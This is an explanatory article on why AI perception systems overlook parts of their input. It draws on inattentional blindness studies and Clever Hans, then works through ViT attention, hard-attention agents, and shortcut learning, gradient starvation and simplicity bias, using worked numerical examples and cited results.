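# Attention bottlenecks and learned shortcuts in AI perception systems

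## What does it mean for an AI system to overlook something?

AI perception systems turn images, video or other sensor data into an output, such as a label, a written answer or a steering command. Many base that output on a small part of the input and can still score well on standard tests. Sometimes this happens because engineers built in an attention bottleneck, a part of the system that lets only a limited portion of the input reach later processing. In other cases, the system learned a shortcut during training. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a property of the input that nobody meant it to use, so it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Either can produce a blind spot, which is a kind of input, or a difference between inputs, that the system systematically fails to take into account.

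Psychologists met both problems long before there were AI systems to study, narrow attention in people and a learned shortcut in a horse.

### The gorilla and the horse

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed 192 viewers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and one in black. Each viewer silently counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman who either carried an open umbrella or wore a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds. When asked immediately afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual, 46% of the viewers had not noticed the woman. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else.

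Viewers missed the intruder because they were counting. In an older version of the experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, people who watched without a task always noticed the umbrella woman. What viewers counted also mattered. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of those following the black team noticed it, against 27% of those following the white team. A harder task, keeping separate tallies of bounce passes and aerial passes, reduced the share of viewers who noticed either intruder from 64% to 45%. Position on the screen explains little, since the intruder crossed the path of the players and balls that viewers were tracking. Simons later wrote, in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, that some people looked right at the gorilla and still missed it. The finer breakdowns rest on only twelve viewers for each combination of video and task, but the overall finding that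 about half of viewers noticed the intruder is solid.

Expertise gives limited protection against overlooking things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) had 24 radiologists do a familiar task, searching chest scans for lung nodules, and put an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule into the last case. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not see it.

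Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that Simons co-wrote, that missed findings in medicine should not all be classed together. By their definition, a miss counts as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected and people could do their main task without noticing it. A radiologist who finds one lesion, stops searching and misses another has made a different mistake, perhaps through a different mechanism. The distinction matters in practice because tests of attention and working memory predict how well people do on many ordinary attention tasks, but barely predict who will notice a truly unexpected object. An employer therefore could not solve that problem by hiring people who score well on such tests.

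People who say they missed an object may still have taken in something about it. For decades, the standard test was a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed anything, and researchers counted a "no" as blindness. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added a follow-up question in five experiments with over 25,000 people. In the simplest experiment, a red line flashed at the left or right of the screen while people judged the arms of a cross. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told those 107 about the line and had them guess its side, and 63.6% guessed correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a larger repeat, even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had seen nothing did better than chance as a group.

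The effect is modest. A score of 63.6% could arise if about a quarter of the group knew the side and everyone else guessed, or if most people had a faint trace of it, and a group average can't show which. Nartker and colleagues favour the second explanation, that inattention degrades perception without abolishing it, though they concede that the guesses might draw on unconscious processing. They also found that people lean towards answering "no" when unsure. Simons, who was not involved, accepted the main point, that awareness is not all-or-nothing, in an interview for The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*. A person's report of seeing nothing is therefore weak evidence that they took nothing in.

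The horse, Hans, failed in another way. He belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and seemed to read and know the calendar. An official commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran tests, reported in *Clever Hans*, that separated what the horse might know from what the questioner knew. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

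Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders blocked his view, so he was relying on something he saw. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch his hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number of taps. Pfungst then gave these signals on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Hans would even start tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

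Hans had learned a rule that involved no arithmetic but gave the right answer whenever someone who knew the answer stood in view. AI researchers have adopted the horse's name. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) uses it for models that appear capable while relying on unintended cues. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count and constantly strained to see the questioner. The learned rule had narrowed what the horse took in, so a shortcut and a bottleneck need not be separate faults.

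### How an image model works

An image reaches a computer as a grid of pixels, usually with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. How the system processes these numbers depends on its design. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used design, the Vision Transformer.

The model first cuts the image into square patches that it handles as single units. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches. ViT-Large, one of the 2020 models, took images of 512 by 512 pixels in patches of 16 by 16, which makes 1,024 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned calculation turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the model adds numbers that represent the patch's position. A stack of 24 layers then updates these lists, mixing information between patches. The part of the network that turns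 an image into lists of numbers for later parts to use is called the vision encoder. In a classifier such as ViT-Large, one extra list that belongs to no patch goes through the layers with the others, and the final step computes the label from that list alone, so information in the image can affect the label only if it reaches that list. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, usually joins a vision encoder to a language model.

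As it processes an input, the network computes features. A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as a colour, a texture, an outline or the noise pattern of a particular camera. The network learns its features during training, without anyone specifying them by hand.

Information moves between patches through a calculation called attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer, originally for translating text. For each patch the network computes a "query", a "key" and a "value", all of them lists of numbers. To update one patch, it multiplies that patch's query with the key of every patch, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each sum by √d, where d is the length of the key. The result is a score s for every patch. A function called softmax turns the scores into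 attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

If four patches have scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 1 and 1, which sum to 59.3, so the weights are about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. The first patch scores only three points higher than the second but gets about twenty times the weight. Because the weights always sum to 1, increasing one patch's weight reduces the total left for the others.

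This is a machine version of narrow attention only up to a point. No weight is exactly zero, and each layer runs several such calculations side by side (16 in ViT-Large) with different learned queries and keys. Vaswani and colleagues introduced these parallel "heads" partly because a single average blurs the information it combines. Each layer also adds its result to the lists it received instead of replacing them. A patch with a weight of 0.02 in one head may therefore still affect the output by another path, so a low attention weight does not prove that the model ignored the patch.

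Models use patches instead of single pixels because attention compares every element with every other, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of elements. For a 512 by 512 image, using patches reduces the number of pairs to compare from about 69 billion to about a million.

Training sets the numbers inside the network, 307 million of them in ViT-Large. The network produces outputs for labelled examples, a formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the correct labels, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. This process repeats over millions of images. In this basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with identical outputs get identical losses, even if one relies on the animal's shape and the other on the background.

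Ordinary testing does not separate them either. Developers usually measure accuracy on images set aside from the same collection they train on. Pathak and colleagues point out that the training and test images then share the same biases, which can hide a shortcut completely. The best Vision Transformer of 2020 labelled 88.55% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, but that figure doesn't show which features the model used. To find out, testers need out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data, and the difference has to break the link between the suspected cue and the right answer. Pfungst's hidden cards broke that link, which Hans's public shows, like ordinary tests, had left intact.

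Blocking a cue only partly can be worse than not blocking it at all. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in many trials nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered 72% of those doubtful trials correctly. Counting them as trials in which he could not see, as von Osten did, would suggest that the horse needed no visual signs.

### Ignoring and overlooking

No perceiver can use everything it takes in. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews estimates by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that put human sensory input near a billion bits per second and behavioural output near 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the output figure measures how much uncertainty a person can settle per second about the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text,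 and the rate can be calculated from the typing speed and the unpredictability of the characters. Critics reply that the limit holds for deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of a person's information. Even if they are right, much of the input goes unused.

An image classifier compresses its input just as heavily. A 512 by 512 colour image, at the usual eight bits per number, holds about 6.3 million bits, while a choice among a thousand labels holds about 10. The classifier is supposed to discard nearly everything, and a model that changed its answer with every shift in lighting would be useless. A system overlooks something only when it fails to take into account something that bears on its task. The same feature can be relevant to one task and irrelevant to another. Camera noise, for example, is irrelevant to naming the animal in a photograph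 but may be decisive for telling whether the photograph is a fake.

Warning people about one blind spot does not widen their attention. In Simons's 2010 sequel to the gorilla video, viewers who expected the gorilla watched for it so closely that they missed other unexpected events in the scene.

### Four ways to miss something

Suppose a warehouse system checks a camera image to see whether a loading bay is clear, then describes what it found. A cable lies across the floor, but the description doesn't mention it. Information about the cable may have been lost at any of four points, and each requires a different check.

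| What went wrong | In the warehouse | How a tester could tell |
|---|---|---|
| It never entered the system | The camera points elsewhere, or software shrinks the image until the cable disappears | Inspect the exact input that the model receives |
| It entered but the system did not encode it | The vision encoder produces practically the same numbers with and without the cable | Compare those numbers for the photo and for a copy without the cable |
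| The system encoded it but did not use it | The numbers differ, yet the verdict does not depend on the difference | Train a probe, a small model that reads a given fact out of another model's internal activity, to detect the cable; then see whether removing the cable changes the verdict |
| The system used it but did not report it | The cable turns the verdict to "not clear", and the description leaves it out | Remove the cable from the photo and watch the verdict change |

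The copy without the cable is a counterfactual image, meaning a copy with one thing changed to test whether the output also changes.

The human cases fit this scheme imperfectly. Hans apparently never looked at the balls he was supposed to count, so he took in no information about their number. The people who denied seeing the red line and then picked the side it was on had, at least as a group, encoded something that they left out of their first report. Simons and Chabris note in passing that objects people do not consciously perceive can still influence their later decisions, which would be use without report. We cannot tell from the yes-or-no answers which of these happened to the viewers who missed the gorilla.

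The boundaries are also matters of degree. An encoder may register the cable so faintly that only a very sensitive probe can detect it, and a verdict may depend on the cable only in good light.

Models are easier than people to test repeatedly for oversights. A person yields only one clean trial, because once asked about something unusual, they start to expect it. A model with fixed weights and no record of earlier sessions can process the same photograph a thousand times, with and without the cable, and earlier runs won't affect later ones. Researchers can therefore find the stage at which information about the cable is lost before they choose a repair. A sharper camera, for example, won't help a system that already encodes the cable but doesn't use that information.

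## What happens when a system is built to look at only part of its input?

Engineers sometimes discard most of an image on purpose, hoping that a program with less to process will be harder to distract. Inspired by human inattentional blindness, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent, a program that chooses actions in an environment, in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. They trained it separately to steer a car around a track and to dodge fireballs in a room from the shooting game Doom. Most such agents at the time had access to the whole picture. Google Research's *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* raises the possibility that restricting this access improves performance.

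### From a full frame to twenty numbers

The software first shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels, then slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it, four pixels at a time. The window fits in 23 positions in each direction, which gives 529 overlapping patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch holds 147 numbers.

The agent then computes a query and a key for every patch, as a transformer does, but with only four numbers in each. It compares all the patches with one another and applies softmax to produce the attention matrix, a 529-by-529 table in which every row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues treat a row as one patch's vote, split into fractions among all the patches, itself included, so the sum of a column is the total vote that one patch receives. The agent ranks the patches by these totals, keeps the top K and drops the rest. In both games K was 10, so the agent dropped 519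 patches from every frame.

For each of the ten selected patches, the agent passes on only the position of the centre, as two numbers, and leaves out what the patch contains. This reduces a frame of 27,648 numbers to 20. The controller, a small network with 16 units that carries some memory from frame to frame, turns those 20 numbers into an action.

A version with four patches and K = 1 shows how the voting works. Suppose patches A and D show grass, B shows the edge of the road, and C shows the red-and-white marker at a bend.

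| | for A | for B | for C | for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's vote | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B's vote | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C's vote | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| D's vote | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **0.40** | **1.40** | **1.80** | **0.40** |

C has the highest total, so the controller receives C's position. Suppose a billboard then appears on the grass in D, and D's row changes to 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. (In practice the other patches' votes for D would change too, but this example holds them fixed.) B's total rises to 1.85 and C's falls to 1.45, so the controller receives B's position instead. The change in D alone switched the result, even though D was not selected either time.

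Discarded patches can therefore still affect the action, but only by changing which positions the agent selects. Nothing in the controller's input describes the billboard. The bottleneck also comes late, because the agent processes every patch before it discards any.

### Results with familiar and altered scenery

The attention agent has 3,667 learned parameters, compared with about 4.7 million in the World Model, an earlier agent that compresses the full frame into a short code. In the car game, an agent earns points for each new piece of track and loses a tenth of a point per time step. An average above 900 over 100 runs counts as solving the task, and the attention agent averaged 914. In the Doom game, an agent earns one point per time step survived, up to 2,100, and the threshold for solving it is 750. The attention agent averaged 1,125, but single runs varied widely, with a standard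 deviation of 589.

Tang and colleagues then changed the scenery without retraining the agents and ran each agent 100 times per change. They compared their agent with three that process the full frame: the World Model, a version of it that a genetic algorithm had trained as a single unit, and an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The table gives average scores.

| Scenery | Attention agent | World Model | Evolved World Model | PPO agent |
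|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car game, unchanged | 914 | 901 | 859 | 865 |
| Shifted road and grass colours | 866 | 655 | 442 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 675 | 615 |
| Red blob on the screen | 898 | 446 | 833 | 855 |
| Doom game, unchanged | 1,125 | 959 | – | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – | – |
| Different floor texture | 1,120 | 218 | – | – |
| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – | – |

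The attention agent kept most of its score in every test, and the World Model fell far behind it. However, the blob test shows that a network can cope with a red blob without discarding patches. The PPO agent lost only 10 points there and the evolved World Model lost 26, compared with 16 for the attention agent. In Doom, the runs vary enough that the drop with floating text could be due to chance, but the drop with higher walls probably is not.

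Tang and colleagues chose all six changes to leave intact everything the task depends on, and they acknowledge that such tests suit attention-based methods. The agent failed under other changes. When the researchers drew a second lane parallel to the real one, the car crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with YouTube videos, the agent selected patches on a cat with a white belly, and the car stopped. With random noise as the background, the average score fell to −58.

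Retraining in the noise helped only partly. The new agent averaged 577 when it kept ten patches (K = 10), all of them on the noise and none on the road. It had apparently learned to steer away from the noise. Keeping 20 patches raised the average to 660, and keeping five lowered it to 452.

In a follow-up paper, *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) replaced the grass with four different pictures. The original agent averaged between −56 and −107 on them. A car that reaches no new track in a full run of 1,000 steps scores −100, so the agent was hardly driving. They then trained an agent with an extra attention layer in front, so that it selected its top ten patches using processed codes instead of raw colours. Its averages on the four pictures ranged from 171 to 661, though it scored lower than the original on the normal track (801 against 901). Because the new agent still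 kept only ten patches, the results suggest that the original failure had more to do with how the agent ranked patches than with how few it kept. However, the extra layer also received earlier frames and the agent's last action, which may account for some of the improvement.

Rare failures occur on ordinary tracks too. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ran the attention agent and the World Model two million times each on randomly generated tracks. The agents' average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but the attention agent scored 150 or less in about 2.5 of every 100,000 runs, and the World Model in about one. That is only about 50 and 20 bad runs in total, and the agents differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the bottleneck. A test of 100 runs, the usual number for this game, would almost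 never reveal such a failure.

### Why robustness and blindness come together

The controller receives only an ordered list of ten patch positions from each frame. If the scene changes but the same ten patches win in the same order, the controller gets the same input and, with the same memory of earlier frames, chooses the same action. This makes the agent robust to a new floor texture, but it would also make the agent fail to react to a fallen tree across the road if the patches showing the tree won too few votes. That failure follows from the design but was not measured in the 2020 tests, none of which added a new obstacle that the car had to avoid.

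New objects that do receive votes cause a different problem. Only ten patches are selected, so a patch of cat or noise that enters the top ten displaces a patch of road. The controller cannot detect the substitution because it never receives the patches' contents. Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, describes this as an implicit agreement between the part of the agent that selects patches and the controller. As long as the selected patches always show the same kind of thing, the controller can treat a position alone as "the edge of the road". This also makes a trained agent hard to improve, because any new way of selecting patches disrupts a controller that has adapted to the old one.

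Pinto's own agent has an even tighter bottleneck. It divides the frame into regions of similar colour and passes on the position of only one. In the Doom game, the software first reduces the picture to at most eight colours, and in the trained agent this step erased the fireballs before a region was selected. The agent tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. It averaged 931 points. The patch-based agent, which Pinto retrained on a smaller budget than the original, averaged 959, and the difference was not statistically significant. Constant movement works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so an agent can pass the game's 750-point threshold without detecting the fireballs it has to dodge.

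The patch-based agent selects fireballs, but Pinto suspects that its controller may ignore their positions and rely on the same rhythm. Equal scores are weak evidence for this. One could test it directly by changing the fireball coordinates in the controller's input and checking whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the information passes through the bottleneck but the controller doesn't use it. The fireballs probably carry useful information, since a larger version of Pinto's agent that kept ten regions averaged 1,193 and seemed to react to them more. However, other settings had also changed.

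A tighter bottleneck may generalise worse, even though it lets in fewer distractions. In *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022) adapted the patch-based agent to three-dimensional mazes. Agents with a smaller K scored higher but coped less well with mazes that looked different from the training maze. The researchers also ran trained agents on real photographs and reported sensible patch choices, but they judged these by eye and did not use the agents to navigate a robot.

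### Hard and soft selection

Keeping the top ten patches and dropping the rest is called hard attention. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described earlier. In the softmax example with four patches, hard selection with K = 1 would remove three of them. Soft attention leaves those three about 8% of the weight in that calculation, and other heads and layers may give them more.

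A transformer's attention does not completely exclude any part of the input. Some parts may still have no effect on the answer, because their contribution is too small or because later layers have learned to filter it out. But this depends on the learned parameters and may change with more training or a different question. In the hard-attention agent, the architecture guarantees that the controller never receives the contents of any patch.

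The two kinds also differ in how engineers can train them. The usual method, gradient descent, estimates how a tiny change to each number in the network would affect the result. With a top-ten rule, a tiny change to a patch's total normally leaves the ranking unchanged and has no effect, but the output jumps when two patches swap places. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report that Ha gave this in a talk as a reason for turning to evolutionary methods. Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method that tests 256 variants of the agent per round, using only their game scores.

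Hard selection is older than the transformer. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) built a network, described in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, that takes in an image as a series of glimpses, each sharp in the centre and coarser further out. After every glimpse, the network picks the next location. The team trained these choices with a different method, reinforcement learning, which made locations more likely to be chosen if they had led to a correct final label.

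The approach did well on cluttered images. In one test, a handwritten digit lay somewhere in a 100 by 100 pixel image among eight fragments of other digits. The network mislabelled 10.8% of the images after eight glimpses, while a convolutional network of about the same size, the standard design for images at the time, mislabelled 16.5%. On small images without clutter, the network mislabelled 42.9% after a single randomly placed glimpse and 1.3% after six. Because each glimpse helps to determine where the next one falls, a network like this can return to something it has missed if an earlier glimpse contained some hint of it.

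*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) combines soft weights with a bottleneck in a driving network at Waymo, the self-driving car company. The network starts from a top-down map of the car's surroundings, which other software has drawn from the sensor data. It weights the locations on this map and compresses the result into a short list of numbers. When the road layout also had to pass through the bottleneck, either the attention spread thinly or the driving predictions got worse, so Kim and Bansal routed the layout around it. The resulting network predicted human drivers' paths slightly better than the same network without attention, whereas adding soft attention alone made the predictions worse.

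Kim and Bansal's failure cases include intersections where the attention map largely left out the oncoming lanes. They suggest that the network may not have used the lanes, or that the map may not correctly show what the network used. The second explanation is plausible because information about the lanes could have reached the network's output through the separate path, which bypasses the bottleneck.

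## Why does training favour a few easy features?

A network can end up using very little of its input even when its design doesn't limit what it receives. The narrowing then happens during training, which settles on one of the many rules that give the right answers.

### Rules that pass the same tests

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) arranges the possible rules in nested groups. The largest group contains every rule, including useless ones. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, and inside those are the rules that also work on new data of the same kind. At the centre is the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in ways that people expect it to handle. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new data of the same kind but are not the intended rule.

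They illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The table applies the scheme to this task.

| Possible rule | Fits the training images | Works on similar new images | Works when the shapes move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | No | No | No |
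| Memorise every training image | Yes | No | No |
| Go by location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Go by shape | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network learned to classify by location. It did well on new images with the familiar layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the label. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

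Location is not an obviously simple rule here, because knowing that a shape is on the left helps only if you also know whether it is at the top or the bottom. The rule was easy for this network because its layers were fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, would have prevented this shortcut. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the data.

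### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable models, is small enough to follow by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut x₁ has size 4 and agrees with the label in 95% of cases, so it equals 4y in those cases and −4y in the rest. The intended feature x₂ has size 1 and always agrees, so it equals y. The model computes a score

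s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss for one example is log(1 + exp(−ys)).

Gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times the average of p·y·x, where x is the feature and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(ys))

Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every example. The average of y·x₁ is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.6, and the average of y·x₂ is 1, so after one step the weights are in the ratio 3.6 to 1. The shortcut's value is also four times larger, so it contributes 14.4 times as much to the score. It therefore determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree, and the model misclassifies all of the exceptional 5%.

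The next table continues the calculation with a learning rate of 0.1 and all the data in every step. The contributions are 4w₁ and w₂.

| Steps | Shortcut's contribution | Intended feature's contribution | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.05 | Wrong |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.2 | Wrong |
| 35 | 2.6 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| About 240 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Turning from wrong to right |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Right |
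| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 10.7 | Right |

The model comes to rely on the intended feature because of the exceptions. Every example pushes the intended feature's weight up. Ordinary examples also push the shortcut's weight up, while exceptions push it down. At first the ordinary examples dominate because there are 19 times as many of them. As the model becomes confident about them, p shrinks and they push less, while the exceptions are still misclassified and keep pushing hard. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the two groups balance, but the intended feature's weight keeps growing.

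The turn is slow for the same reason. The average push on the intended feature's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.09 by step 35, because by then the model already uses the shortcut to classify most of the examples that could have taught it to use x₂. Accuracy stays at 95% until about step 240, both in training and on similar test data. A developer who stopped training before then would have a model that scores well but fails whenever the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

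Even after a million steps, the shortcut supplies about 12% of the score on ordinary examples, because its contribution settles near 1.5 while the other feature's grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result. If some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, logistic regression converges towards the direction with the largest margin, which leaves the most room between the boundary and the nearest example. In the worked example, that direction gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight on it brings the exceptions closer to the boundary. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the rate of convergence for a fixed step size is 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps, and that much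 larger step sizes speed it up.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study the same kind of two-feature task. They point out that a largest-margin classifier should easily ignore the shortcut, but they found that it didn't with real images. They represented handwritten digits by a long list of numbers, added a two-valued "background colour" that agreed with the label more often than not, and reversed the colours at test time. The more strongly colour and label were linked in training, the worse the classifier did, although the digits alone were enough to classify every training image.

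Richer data give a model other ways to fit the examples that contradict a shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, an intended feature of size 1 that always agreed with it, and 298 noise features. Their linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. When they tested the model on new examples with the shortcut's link to the label reversed, it got fewer than 40% right, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

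The noise explains the difference, because the 298 random numbers attached to each training example distinguish it from the others. The model can therefore correct the 100 or so exceptions by fitting their noise. Relying on the shortcut plus some noise takes smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, and the largest-margin solution is the one that reaches a given margin with the smallest weights. Puli and colleagues proved that under such conditions this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Longer training therefore helps only if the model cannot memorise the exceptions, and a photograph contains far more than 298 incidental details that could be used to memorise it.

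### How one feature starves another

The fading push in the worked example is an instance of gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), feature A starves feature B if strengthening A reduces the fully trained network's response to B. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the same examples contain both. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models in their parameters, and considers two features at a time.

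A slight change in the data can cause starvation, as a small experiment shows. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

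Their test with coloured digits is a less clear case. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. The network scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on greyscale images. However, the experimenters had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that read every digit's shape perfectly would match the label only 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better guide in training, and even a learner with no bias towards easy features would have used it.

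Classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities is a better test, because the hair itself determines the label. The training images included 1,387 photographs of blond men, or 0.85% of the total, but these counterexamples were not enough to stop a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from associating hair colour with gender. It classified 94.6% of the test images correctly overall, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men, its worst group.

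Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training, ignoring weaker features protects the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large networks generalise as well as they do.

### Simple features

The shortcut in the worked example was easy because it was large. A feature can also be easy because it needs only a simple boundary. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from the feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, which the paper calls a 5-slab, the boundary needs four pieces.

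Shah and colleagues gave networks 50 features, each of which determined the label perfectly. One was linear and the other 49 were 5-slabs. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled some of them among the test examples, which broke their link to the label, and left the others unchanged. Shuffling all 49 slabs had no effect on the classifications, but shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so inability to learn the slabs does not explain the result.

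They repeated the test with pictures. Each image showed either a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car or a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their answers. GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

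In these tests the simple feature also predicted every label, so networks could ignore the others without losing accuracy on similar data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear feature less reliable, so that it could predict at most 95% of labels, and combined it with 7-slabs that predicted all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data, although the same networks reached 100% when they had only the slabs. When trained with both features, most of the networks fitted more than 99% of the training examples. Since they were not using the slabs, they had probably memorised many of the examples that the linear feature could not predict, much as Puli's linear model did.

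It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in other data. They gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues call the wider claim a conjecture.

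### How predictive and how available

A network may use a feature more than its reliability justifies because the feature is large or simple. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the logistic regression example, the shortcut is less predictive (95% against 100%) but more available.

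One experiment used inputs of 100 numbers built from two hidden features. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right less often but up to 64 times larger. Because the shortcut carried some useful information, each network's reliance on it was measured against that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did when the shortcut was large enough, even if it was right only 85% of the time. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers.

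Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict the worked example. The results differ because of the data and the length of training. When neither feature is perfectly predictive, as in Hermann's experiment, a linear model has a single best set of weights. Making a feature four times larger cuts its best weight to a quarter and leaves the predictions unchanged, so size affects only the path training takes to those weights. Puli's model kept its bias because the noise let it fit the exceptions, and Hermann's inputs contained no such noise. Hermann and colleagues also did a simplified mathematical analysis of a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They found that nonlinearity adds its own bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

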